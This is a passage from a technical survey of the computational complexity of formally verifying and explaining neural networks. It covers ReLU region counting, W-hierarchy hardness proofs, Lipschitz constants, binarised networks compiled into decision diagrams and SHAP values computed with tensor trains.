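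If there are two inputs, we can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. The hundredth line crosses each of the 99 earlier lines at most once. These crossings divide it into at most 100 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Starting from a single region, 100 lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions, compared with about 10^30 activation patterns. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes make at most

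```
C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)
```

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k hyperplanes out of n. For fixed d, this grows roughly like n^d / d!, which is polynomial in the number of neurons.

### Listing the regions and checking each one

The formula limits how many patterns occur but doesn't identify them. One way to find them is to keep a list of regions and add the hyperplanes one by one. For each region on the list, linear programming can determine whether the new hyperplane passes through it. If it does, the two resulting parts replace that region on the list. For 100 neurons and two inputs, this takes at most 166,750 such tests.

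The algorithm then solves one linear programme per region, as Sälzer and Lange's method solves one per activation pattern. If no region contains a violation, the requirement holds.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, worked out the cost of this approach for networks that serve as controllers. For one hidden layer of n neurons, d inputs and m outputs, they need at most about

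```
m · d² · n^(d + 2) / d!
```

steps for each inequality in the output requirement, multiplied by the cost of solving one linear programme. With two inputs, this grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons.

They prove a similar bound for two-level lattice networks, which have more layers but a special structure. Such a network computes N linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The order of the N values determines which linear function reaches the output. This order changes only where two functions are equal, so N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. The resulting bound grows like M · N^(2d + 3) for d inputs, or M · N^7 for two inputs.

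Ferlez and Shoukry tested their method on random lattice networks with two inputs and between 8 and 64 linear functions. With 64 functions, there are 2,016 lines and at most about two million regions. The time to list the regions grew almost in proportion to their number. In another experiment, they checked whether a controlled system that starts in a given set of states is still in that set one step later. This property never held for their random systems, so the program could usually stop early at a counterexample. If the property had held, the program would have had to visit every region.

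Any ReLU network can be rewritten as a lattice network, but this may not make it easier to verify. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that some deep networks compute exponentially many different linear functions, and that an equivalent lattice network needs a separate entry for each one.

### What this means for explanations

Checking a sufficient reason is a verification query, so the same method applies when the features are real numbers in given intervals. The fixed features are constants, so absorbing them into the biases of the first layer leaves a network whose only inputs are the free features. Suppose an image classifier has 784 pixels as inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Listing all its regions is infeasible, but checking whether 782 given pixels are a sufficient reason leaves only two pixels free and involves at most 5,051 regions. Each further free pixel makes the check harder,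 which is a problem for software that looks for a subset-minimal reason by dropping one feature after another.

If the network has only a few input features, d in total, one can also find a minimum sufficient reason by checking all 2^d sets of features, which is 32 sets for five features. The same search can find the minimum change by testing whether altering the features in each set can change the decision.

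When the inputs are real numbers, counting is replaced by computing volumes. The probability that a uniformly random input gets output 1 is the volume where the output is 1, summed over the regions, divided by the volume of the box. For fixed d, known algorithms compute such volumes exactly in polynomial time. This probability is also the average output, and SHAP values require one such average for each of the 2^d sets of fixed features. All the queries therefore take polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs.

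### Every further layer cuts the regions again

A neuron in a deeper layer can switch in several places. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1, whose first hidden layer has two neurons that together compute

```
t = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)
```

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second-layer neuron that computes max(0, t − 1/2) switches twice, at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4.

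Within each region created by the first layer, the values entering the second layer are linear functions of the network's input. Each second-layer neuron therefore cuts each region with at most one hyperplane, which may differ from region to region. The layer's n neurons divide each region into at most the number of pieces given by the formula above. The same holds for every later layer, so the bound for a network with H hidden layers is the one-layer bound raised to the power H.

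Froese and colleagues turn this into an algorithm in their verification paper, presented at ICLR 2026 and extended that September. The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and stores, for each region, the inequalities that define it and the linear function the network computes there. For a network of width n, this takes about n^(Hd) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The permitted inputs can be any set described by linear inequalities, so conditions such as x1 ≤ x2 can also link the features.

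The following table gives the largest possible number of regions according to this bound if every hidden layer has 100 neurons:

| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,201 | about 1 million |
| 2 | 5,051 | about 26 million | about 10^11 |
| 3 | 166,751 | about 3 × 10^10 | about 5 × 10^15 |
| 5 | about 79 million | about 6 × 10^15 | about 5 × 10^23 |
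| 10 | about 2 × 10^13 | about 4 × 10^26 | about 7 × 10^39 |

A trained network may have far fewer regions than the bound allows. The bound depends on how many inputs the network has. Researchers often assume that images and other high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension, but a network that takes 784 pixels still has 784 inputs.

### Why the number of inputs stays in the exponent

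Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs even with one hidden layer, so an algorithm that takes, say, 2^d · n³ steps for d inputs and a network of size n is unlikely to exist. They show this for the positivity problem, which asks whether some real input gives a positive output.

The proof by Froese and colleagues uses a version of the clique problem in which every vertex has one of k colours. The task is to choose one vertex of each colour so that all the chosen vertices are joined to one another. They build a network with one input per colour, and the input's value indicates which vertex to choose.

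First, they give each vertex a positive integer as a label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property. Suppose the red vertices have labels 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the only blue one 13. The graph has these five edges:

| Edge | Sum of the labels |
|---|---|
| 2–4 | 6 |
| 1–8 | 9 |
| 1–13 | 14 |
| 2–13 | 15 |
| 4–13 | 17 |

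The network then adds up many narrow spikes, each of which needs three hidden neurons:

```
spike(z) = max(0, 8z + 1) − max(0, 16z) + max(0, 8z − 1)
```

This function is 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For every vertex, the network has a spike where the input for the vertex's colour equals the vertex's label. For every edge, it has a spike, twice as wide, where the two inputs for the endpoints' colours add up to the sum of the endpoints' labels.

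On the input (2, 4, 13), each number matches a vertex and each pairwise sum matches an edge, so the three vertices form a clique and the output is 6. On the input (1, 4, 13), the output is 5, because 1 + 4 = 5 matches no edge. In general, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a suitable clique, and at least 1 lower if it does not.

Allowing inputs that are not whole numbers does not create false solutions. If the output is less than 1 below the maximum, every input must lie within 1/8 of some vertex's label. The sum of two inputs then lies within 1/4 of the sum of the two labels. Since all these sums are different whole numbers, a positive edge spike can only come from the edge between those two vertices. This would fail if the labels were 1, 2, 3 and 4, because an edge between 1 and 4 would produce the same spike as an edge between 2 and 3.

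After we subtract a constant, the network's output can be positive exactly when there is a clique. The network has k inputs, so an FPT algorithm for positivity with the number of inputs d as the parameter would give an FPT algorithm for clique with k as the parameter. If we restrict the inputs to a large box, the earlier argument about the empty set shows that checking a sufficient reason is hard too.

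The proof also limits how small the exponent can be. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, clique cannot be solved in time f(k) · N^g(k), where N is the input size and g grows more slowly than k. Positivity then cannot be solved with an exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as the square root of d. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the exponent could be reduced by a constant factor, for example halved.

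Small or sparse weights don't help, because every hidden neuron in this construction takes at most two inputs and has small whole-number weights. Froese and colleagues can also remove all the biases by adding one more input. The problem therefore stays hard even if the permitted inputs form a tiny ball, as with the NP-hardness proof in the previous section.

With more hidden layers, the problem moves up the W-hierarchy. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is W[H]-hard for H hidden layers. In the standard problem behind W[H], one must satisfy a formula with H alternating levels of AND and OR by setting exactly k variables to true. The k inputs of the network give the numbers of these variables. The first hidden layer translates the numbers into spikes, and the later neurons evaluate the formula one level at a time. For instance, if the values v1, …, vm lie between 0 and 1, two neurons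 can compute a substitute for OR:

```
max(0, v1 + … + vm) − max(0, v1 + … + vm − 1)
```

This is positive exactly when at least one of the values is positive, and it never exceeds 1. It isn't known whether W[H] is the exact level of the problem. Even with one hidden layer, positivity could be harder than W[1].

### One input is not enough if the depth is unlimited

A network with one input and fixed depth is easy to verify, because H hidden layers of n neurons divide the line into at most (n + 1)^H intervals, and the network is linear on each. But the number of intervals can grow exponentially with the depth. Each time we apply the function t above to its own output, we add one hidden layer of two neurons and double the number of linear pieces. A hundred such layers, with 200 neurons in total, produce 2^100 pieces.

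Froese and colleagues use depth to pack all the information from k inputs into one number. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and we want to set three of them to true. The input 472 can stand for variables 4, 7 and 2. To read the first digit, the network uses nine approximate step functions, each made from two neurons:

```
max(0, 2(x − 100a) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − 100a))      for a = 1, …, 9
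```

Each is 0 if x is at most 100a − 1 and 1 if x is at least 100a. For x = 472, the first four are 1 and the others are 0, so they add up to 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, and the next layer extracts the 7 in the same way. Later layers evaluate the formula and give a positive output only if it has a solution, so an input such as 472.3, for which the steps may produce fractions instead of digits, cannot cause a false positive.

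Positivity is therefore NP-hard with a single input. It is also hard with depth as the parameter, since under the exponential time hypothesis the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of hidden layers. The layers that read the digits are wide, but Bournez and colleagues' result, mentioned earlier, shows that the problem stays hard with one real input at width 4.

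This also affects some networks with many inputs. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own network and adds up the results, so each of these networks has only one input. Nevertheless, *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that checking a sufficient reason for such a model is coNP-hard if the features are real numbers. If the depth is fixed, one can find the lowest and highest output of each small network by listing its intervals, which removes the difficulty.

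Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent must grow with the square of H + d when both increase together, not just with the sum itself. Froese and colleagues show this by distributing the digits over several inputs. For instance, 100 digits can be split across ten inputs with ten digits each, which the network reads in parallel in about ten layers. The sum of the depth and the number of inputs is then only a little over 20, but the problem is as hard as choosing 100 variables.

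### Injectivity: an exception for one layer

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. This matters when someone needs to recover a network's input from its output. With two input variables, x1 and x2, a single layer of ReLU neurons that outputs max(0, x1), max(0, −x1), max(0, x2) and max(0, −x2) is injective. Without the last neuron, the layer is not injective, because every input with x1 = 1 and x2 ≤ 0 gives the same outputs.

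A layer is injective exactly when the weight vectors of the active neurons span all d dimensions in every region. Otherwise, the input can move in some direction without changing any active neuron. Listing the regions is one way to test this condition, but Froese and colleagues' earlier paper on injectivity gives a faster algorithm that takes (d + 1)^d steps, times a polynomial. Deciding injectivity is coNP-complete when d is unlimited.

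The algorithm searches for a bad region, where the active neurons do not span the space. It works as follows:

1. Keep a set of neurons that we assume to be active, starting with none, and consider only inputs for which they are active.
2. Ignore every neuron whose weight vector is a combination of theirs, because it adds no new direction.
3. Use a linear programme to look for an input at which all the remaining neurons are inactive. If there is one, it lies in a bad region.
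4. If there is none, at least one remaining neuron is active at every input under consideration. By Helly's theorem, a classical result about convex sets, some d + 1 of these neurons are enough to guarantee this. Add each of them to the set in turn and repeat the search.

Every addition brings a new direction, so each branch of the search ends after at most d additions. With five inputs, there are at most 6^5 = 7,776 branches, regardless of how many neurons the layer has. This shortcut does not work for positivity, because a few active neurons do not determine whether the output can become positive.

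The advantage disappears with a second hidden layer. For any network f with one output, Froese and colleagues construct a deeper one that takes an additional input t, passes x through unchanged, and also outputs

```
t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x))
```

If f(x) ≤ 0, this always increases with t, so different values of t give different outputs. If f(x) > 0, it decreases between t = 0 and t = f(x), and the values t = f(x) and t = −f(x) give the same output. The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive. So deciding injectivity is W[1]-hard in d for two hidden layers, and even harder for deeper networks.

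Adding a second hidden layer has a similar effect on two other questions. With one hidden layer, one can decide in polynomial time whether a network outputs 0 everywhere and whether it computes a convex function, regardless of the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues show that both questions become hard with two hidden layers, even when parameterized by the number of inputs.

### Lipschitz constants

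The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. For example, if the final score is 3 and L is 2, an input change of length less than 1.5 cannot make the score negative. The constant therefore gives a quick guarantee that small changes are harmless, although larger changes may be harmless too.

The network is linear inside each region, so its steepest slope there is easy to calculate. Listing the regions and taking the largest slope gives L in about n^(Hd) steps. Froese and colleagues show that computing L exactly is W[H]-hard in the number of inputs, and that the exponent must again grow in proportion to d.

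With two or more hidden layers, even a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. If we pass a network's output through one more ReLU neuron, the Lipschitz constant of the result is 0 if the original output is never positive, and positive otherwise. An estimate within any factor would therefore solve the positivity problem. If the depth is unlimited, estimation is hard even with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) has an especially direct construction for one input. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^n pieces, one for each assignment of a formula's n variables. The slope on each piece is proportional to the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies, so finding the steepest piece means finding the assignment that satisfies the most clauses.

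The Lipschitz constant L can be approximated for networks with one hidden layer if all the output weights are positive, which makes the network convex. Computing L exactly is still W[1]-hard for these networks if we measure changes by Euclidean distance. Several groups proved this independently in 2026. One of the papers, *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues), notes that an AI pipeline also found a proof.

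Approximating L is easier because we only need to test a finite set of input directions. Removing the biases from such a network does not change L, which then equals the largest output on any input of length 1. Testing a direction at an angle θ from the best one gives an output of at least L · cos θ. With two inputs, 23 evenly spaced directions are enough to find L to within 1%. With d inputs and a permitted relative error of ε, the number of directions needed grows roughly like (1/ε)^((d − 1)/2).

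Das and colleagues report that Yang Cao, Haoran Qi and Hanzhi Wang obtained a deterministic algorithm in 2026 that has the same dependence on ε and also works for many other distance measures. Froese and colleagues give a randomised alternative that replaces the hidden neurons with a smaller set, whose size depends only on d and ε, and then lists the regions of the smaller network.

For an error of 1%, each additional input multiplies the factor (1/ε)^((d − 1)/2) by ten. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that deterministic algorithms cannot completely avoid this kind of growth. Unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable, no deterministic algorithm runs in time f(d) times a fixed polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε.

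## Does binarising a network make the queries tractable?

Binarising a network makes the queries tractable only if the network is also narrow. In a binarised neural network (BNN), all weights and activations are +1 or −1, and the inputs are usually binary too. Engineers use BNNs on small devices because each weight takes up only one bit of memory. Binarising rules out the large weights that made counting hard for a single neuron, but it doesn't limit the network's size, and a BNN with enough neurons can still encode any Boolean formula.

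### Wide binarised networks are still hard

Audemard and colleagues studied nine explanation and verification queries. Three of them are familiar: finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason, finding the minimum change, and counting. The other six are:

- listing the inputs that get a given decision;
- finding how far away the most distant input with the same decision is;
- testing whether a feature never matters;
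- testing whether raising a feature can only push the decision one way;
- testing whether every input with a given decision has the same value for some feature;
- finding the fewest 1s in the input that preserve the decision when every other feature is set to 0.

The last query differs from finding a minimum sufficient reason because it sets all the other features to 0 instead of leaving them free. All nine queries are tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for binarised neural networks, even those with one hidden layer.

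The proof builds a BNN that computes a formula made of clauses, with one hidden neuron per clause. A clause contains only a few variables, but every input affects a neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1. Audemard and colleagues therefore feed each variable into the network twice. Both copies get the same weight if the variable occurs in the clause. Otherwise, one gets +1 and the other −1, so they cancel out.

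This assumes that the two copies of each variable always agree. If the copies can change separately, adding 2n hidden neurons for n variables allows the network to reject inputs whose copies differ. These neurons check that n different signed sums of the differences are all 0.

### A binarised neuron counts

Consider a neuron with n inputs. Each input that agrees with its weight adds 1 to the weighted sum, and each input that disagrees subtracts 1. If a inputs agree, the sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n. With a bias of b, the neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when

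```
a ≥ R,   where R = (n − b)/2, rounded up
```

The neuron counts agreements and compares the count with a threshold R. Most BNNs also rescale each sum before taking its sign, a step called batch normalisation. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for this case. Rescaling by a positive factor only shifts R, while a negative factor makes the neuron count disagreements instead.

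The counter can stop at R, because further agreements make no difference. It therefore needs only R + 1 values, from 0 to R.

In an ordinary BNN, R is not small. With a bias of 0, it is half the number of inputs, or 392 for an image of 784 pixels. A neuron with 784 weights and R = 10 would output −1 only if at least 775 pixels disagreed with their weights, which makes it nearly useless. Small thresholds are more realistic if weights may also be 0, because each neuron can then count only a few inputs. For this reason, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* treats R as a measure of sparsity. Training can also lower the thresholds.

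### From counters to a decision diagram

The loan network from the first section can be written as a BNN with two hidden neurons. If we write 1 and 0 for +1 and −1, it looks like this:

```
A = 1 if at least 3 of these hold:       x1 = 1,  x2 = 0,  x3 = 0
B = 1 if at least 3 of these hold:       x1 = 0,  x2 = 1,  x3 = 0
output = 1 if at least 2 of these hold:  A = 0,  B = 0
```

A detects the applicant (1,0,0) and B detects (0,1,0). The network refuses only these two applicants, the ones whose income reports differ and who have no guarantor.

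Now read the features in order and keep one counter for A and one for B. Both start at 0. After x1, the counters are (1,0) if x1 = 1 and (0,1) if x1 = 0. After x2, there are three possibilities:

| x1 and x2 | Counters | If x3 = 0 | If x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 or 0, 0 | (1,1) | approve | approve |
| 1, 0 | (2,0) | refuse | approve |
| 0, 1 | (0,2) | refuse | approve |

The first row covers two beginnings, (1,1) and (0,0). Both lead to the same counters, so whatever follows has the same effect on both, and we need to store it only once. If we draw a node for each state of the counters and an arrow for each feature value, we get an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). It resembles a decision tree, except that every path tests the features in the same order and paths can merge.

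The same construction works for larger networks. If the first hidden layer has W neurons with thresholds of at most R, there are at most (R + 1)^W combinations of counter values after each input. The final values determine which of the W neurons are on, and the later layers receive only these W bits. We can run the rest of the network once for each of the 2^W bit patterns and store the decisions. The size of the diagram therefore doesn't depend on the number or width of the later layers.

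For 784 inputs and R = 10, the bound gives the following numbers:

| Neurons in the first layer | States per input | States in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8,624 |
| 3 | 1,331 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 161,051 | about 126 million |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10^10 | about 2 × 10^13 |
| 100 | 11^100, about 10^104 | about 10^107 |

If R = 392 instead, three neurons allow about 5 × 10^10 states. A threshold never needs to exceed d + 1, where d is the number of inputs, so for a fixed width W the number of states is polynomial in d, with an exponent that grows with W. This gives an XP algorithm parameterised by W. If R is also bounded, the diagram grows linearly with d, which gives an FPT algorithm parameterised by W and R together.

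For one hidden layer, this is the same idea as the dynamic programme for small integer weights described earlier. Binary activations extend it to any depth, because later layers receive only bits rather than the exact sums. Narrow ReLU networks pass on real numbers, so the argument does not apply to them.

### Answering queries on the diagram

To check a sufficient reason, we delete the arrows that contradict the fixed features and see which decisions we can still reach. If x3 = 1 in the loan diagram, every path leads to approval, so {x3} is sufficient. Fixing only x1 = 1 is not sufficient, because the path through x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 leads to a refusal. Finding a subset-minimal reason takes d such checks.

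To count the approved inputs, we work backwards from the end. Each node stores how many of its completions lead to approval, which is the sum of the numbers at its two successors. After two features, the node (1,1) has two, and (2,0) and (0,2) have one each. Both nodes after x1 therefore have 2 + 1 = 3, and the start has 3 + 3 = 6, as we found before.

Minimum change works in a similar way. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use a rule that assigns each node the smallest number of changes that leads from there to the opposite decision. Following the arrow for the applicant's own value costs nothing, and following the other arrow costs 1. Take the applicant (1,1,1):

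- From (2,0) or (0,2), one change is enough, namely removing the guarantor. From (1,1), no change leads to a refusal.
- From (1,0), the applicant's own x2 leads to (1,1), which is useless. Changing x2 leads to (2,0), for a total of 2.
- From (0,1), the applicant's own x2 leads to (0,2), for a total of 1. But reaching (0,1) requires changing x1 first, which again makes 2.

The minimum change is therefore 2. Each of these calculations visits every node once, so it takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

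Verification over a region of Boolean inputs is just as simple if the region has a small diagram. For example, checking the inputs that differ from a given image in at most r pixels requires only one more counter, for the number of differences so far. Shi and colleagues also point out that it is quick to find the features that never matter and those that push the decision in only one direction.

### Minimum sufficient reasons

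Finding a minimum sufficient reason can be hard even when the diagram is small. In Barceló and colleagues' hardness proof for decision trees, every path of the tree can test the features in descending order, so the tree is already an ordered decision diagram. The query is therefore NP-complete for diagrams. This is still an improvement over Σ2p, because we can use the diagram to check a proposed reason in polynomial time.

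For a narrow BNN, we can do better by using the network as well as the diagram. Changing a feature raises or lowers each first-layer neuron's count of agreements by 1. With W neurons in that layer, there are at most 2^W patterns of changes (or 3^W if weights can be 0). Features with the same pattern are interchangeable, so whether a set is sufficient depends only on how many features with each pattern it contains. We can try every combination of these numbers and check each one with the diagram.

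With 784 features and two neurons, there are four kinds of features and at most 197^4 choices, about 1.5 billion. With three neurons, there are eight kinds and at most 99^8 choices, about 9 × 10^15. The query therefore takes polynomial time for each fixed W, but the exponent is 2^W, compared with about W for the other queries.

### SHAP values and tensor trains

Arenas and colleagues proved that SHAP values take polynomial time for a large class of circuits that includes ordered decision diagrams, provided that the features are independent. Together with the counter construction, this covers narrow BNNs. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz extend the result to features that depend on one another. They prove three statements about SHAP values for BNNs:

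| What is bounded | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Depth | #P-hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width | XP |
| Width and R | FPT |

The hardness proof reduces from counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula. The network has one hidden neuron per clause, connected only to the clause's three variables, with threshold R = 1 so that it is on if at least one literal is true. The problem therefore remains hard with small thresholds and a single hidden layer if that layer can be wide.

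For the two positive results, the authors turn the network into a *tensor train*. A function of d binary features can be written as a table with 2^d entries. A tensor train stores two small matrices for each feature instead, one for each value. To look up an entry, we take the matrix for each feature's value and multiply them in order. For the loan network, the matrices are:

```
        value 0      value 1

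x1      ( 1  0 )     ( 0  1 )

x2      ( 1  0 )     ( 0  1 )
        ( 0  1 )     ( 1  0 )

x3      ( 1 )        ( 1 )
        ( 0 )        ( 1 )
```

The rows of the x2 matrices stand for x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, and the columns stand for equal and different income reports. For the applicant (1,0,0), the first product is (0 1), so the reports differ. Multiplying this by the column for x3 = 0 gives 0, which means refusal.

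For a general BNN, each row and each column stands for one combination of counter values. An entry is 1 if reading the feature's value changes the counters from the row's combination to the column's. The conversion takes about R^W steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of inputs and layers.

Tensor trains are useful for SHAP values because they make averages easy. To average over a feature, we replace its two matrices by their average. If all three features of the loan network are uniformly random, this gives

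```
( 1/2  1/2 )  ·  ( 1/2  1/2 )  ·  (  1  )   =   3/4
                 ( 1/2  1/2 )     ( 1/2 )
```

which is the approval rate of 6 out of 8. To find the average output v(S) when the features in S are fixed, we use the matrices of the input's own values for those features and averages for the rest.

The SHAP formula still has 2^(d − 1) terms, one for each set, but a set's weight depends only on its size. We can therefore go through the features one by one, either fixing or averaging each, and keep one running total for each size. For the guarantor in the loan example, the gains total 1/4 for the empty set, 1/2 for the two sets with one feature and 0 for the set with both. The weights for these sizes are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the SHAP value is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, as before.

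The matrix products can also run in parallel. Multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs halves their number each round, so 784 matrices need ten rounds. With enough processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size.

### Which inputs the average covers

The average depends on how the free features are distributed. The hardness result holds even for uniformly random features. The positive results also hold for an empirical distribution, which is a list of data points, and for any distribution that can itself be written as a small tensor train. One example is a Markov chain, in which each feature depends only on the one before it. The distribution's matrices combine with those of the network, so their sizes multiply.

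However, the theorem uses a version of SHAP that draws the free features independently of the fixed ones. Suppose each income report is high half the time and the two agree 90% of the time. If x1 is fixed at 1, this version still sets x2 to 1 with probability 50%, while a version that takes x1 into account would do so with probability 90%. The two versions give the same explanations if the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ.

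A tensor train is a tensor network whose small tables are connected in a line. In general, the tables can be connected in any pattern. A wide BNN also has a compact tensor network, a grid with one row of counters for each neuron, but computing SHAP values for general tensor networks is #P-hard. Merging the rows into a single train multiplies their numbers of states together, which gives (R + 1)^W again.

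### Compiling networks into circuits

Knowledge compilation translates a model into a form that makes queries easy. The translation may be slow and its result large, but afterwards each query is fast. Many of the target forms are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates that are both decomposable and deterministic. In a *decomposable* circuit, the inputs of an AND gate never share a feature. In a *deterministic* circuit, at most one input of an OR gate is 1 at a time. If the features are independent, one can then calculate the probability that the circuit outputs 1 by multiplying at the AND gates and adding at the OR gates. Arenas and colleagues show that their SHAP result needs both properties, since dropping either makes the problem #P-hard. They report that Leopoldo Bertossi and Jorge León later used their algorithm on binary neural networks compiled into such circuits.

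Shi and colleagues compile networks with binary inputs and activations but real-valued weights. They first turn each neuron into a decision diagram. If the weights are integers, the diagram's size is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. They then combine the neurons into a *sentential decision diagram*, a kind of deterministic and decomposable circuit that can be exponentially smaller than an OBDD. Combining two sentential decision diagrams takes polynomial time, but the result can grow with every step, so compiling a whole network may take exponential time.

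Their networks distinguished pairs of handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. Each had two convolutional layers, whose neurons each depend on only a small patch of the image, and one output neuron. A network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.7% accuracy became a circuit with 5,900 nodes. The local connections probably help keep the circuit this small, since each neuron in the first layer takes input from only nine pixels.

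Using the circuit, Shi and colleagues found that fixing three white pixels in one image of a 0 guaranteed that the network would classify it as a 0. They could therefore change the other pixels to draw something that looked like a 1 without changing the classification. Finding the shortest reason was feasible here, although the query is NP-complete in general.

They also compared two networks with the same architecture that distinguished the digits 1 and 2. Their accuracies were 98.2% and 96.9%, but over all 2^256 possible images, the minimum change averaged 11.8 pixels for the first network and 3.6 for the second. On the test images, the averages were closer, at 4.5 and 2.6 pixels. Most of the 2^256 images look nothing like digits, so the test-image averages are a better guide to how the networks behave in use.

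Weight precision also mattered. Single neurons with 256 inputs and weights rounded to two digits told 0 from 1 with 98.6% accuracy, and the compilation succeeded. With five digits, the compilation ran out of memory in all ten trials.

### How large the compiled networks are

Zhang and colleagues compiled fully connected BNNs that recognise all ten digits, limiting each run to eight hours. They shrank the images to reduce the number of inputs. The table shows some of their results. For the last two networks, they compiled only the behaviour near a given image, and the figures are averages over ten images.

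| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Accuracy | Inputs covered | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | all | 18,864 | under 1 second |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | all | 153 million | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | all | – | over 8 hours |
| 100 | 100 | 75.2% | up to 4 changed pixels | 1.6 million | 11 minutes |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.2% | up to 6 changed pixels | 2.9 million | 4 minutes |

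None of the networks compiled for all inputs was accurate enough to be useful. The failure with 64 inputs and ten neurons fits the bound above, which allows about 10^15 states per input if the thresholds are around 32.

Compiling the neighbourhood of one image is easier. If at most r pixels change, a neuron's count of agreements changes by at most r, so a first-layer neuron keeps its output if its count is more than r from its threshold. Only the remaining neurons need counters. In the last row of the table, each diagram covers about 3 × 10^14 images. But with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, all ten runs with six changed pixels ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues found that the difficulty of compilation depended more on the number of neurons per layer than on the number of layers.

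An exact count can also reveal errors in approximate methods. Zhang and colleagues compared their program with NPAQ, which estimates how many nearby images a BNN misclassifies. NPAQ was set to give estimates within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%, but only 89 of its 115 estimates (77%) were that close. The exact method was also 5 to 1,340 times faster on these networks.

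### Work since 2025

For larger BNNs, the main alternative to compiling the network is to run a solver for each query. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) builds the neurons' counting rule directly into a satisfiability solver and provides certificates for its answers. The certificates are useful because verification tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in the field's annual competitions. A solver avoids building a diagram, but each new query can take exponential time.

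Research on compilation has continued too, for instance on Bayesian network classifiers in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026). Tensor trains may be a better compilation target than decision diagrams. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) cites a result by Onaka and colleagues that tensor trains are strictly more compact than OBDDs and support the same polynomial-time operations. But they can still grow exponentially when many are multiplied, such as when combining the neurons of a wide layer.

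Another approach is to approximate the model with a tensor network instead of converting it exactly. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) does this for models that predict numbers from tabular data, and computes SHAP values 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling methods of similar accuracy. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out, the values are exact for the fitted tensor network but not for the original model, so errors in the fit can carry over to the explanation.

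## Are narrow networks easy when their values are real numbers?

Narrow networks are hard to verify if their neurons hold exact real numbers, unless each hidden layer has only one neuron. Queries on narrow BNNs take polynomial time at any depth because a binarised neuron passes on only one bit, whereas a ReLU neuron passes on a number that can have any number of digits.

Bournez and colleagues investigated how many neurons per layer make verification hard. Their networks have one input and any number of hidden layers, and the question is whether some permitted input gives output 0. The permitted inputs are either all real numbers between 0 and 1 or a discrete set of numbers that encode truth assignments.

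| Width | Encoded inputs only | All inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

They conjecture that width 2 is NP-hard. The open cases concern only networks with a single input. With many Boolean inputs, width 2 is already hard, because the subset-sum network described earlier has two hidden neurons.

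### One neuron per layer

If every hidden layer has one neuron, each layer turns a number h into max(0, a·h + b), which either never falls or never rises as h grows. The same is true of a chain of such layers, so the output can't rise and then fall as the input increases.

Each layer adds at most two bends to the graph, so a network with L hidden layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces. For 100 layers, that is at most 202 pieces, whereas 100 layers of two neurons can produce 2^100. An algorithm can therefore compute all the pieces, layer by layer. The inputs with output 0 form a single interval, and the algorithm checks whether that interval contains a permitted input.

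Networks of width 1 are also easy when they have more than one real input. The first hidden neuron combines all the inputs into one weighted sum, and two linear programmes find the smallest and largest values of this sum in the permitted region.

### Storing a truth assignment in one number

The hardness proofs start from 3SAT. The usual translation gives each variable its own neuron, which a narrow network cannot afford. Bournez and colleagues instead store the whole assignment in the input x. They write x in base 4 and use one digit per variable, 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, if y1 is true, y2 is false and y3 is true, the digits are 1, 3, 1 and

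```
x = 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64
```

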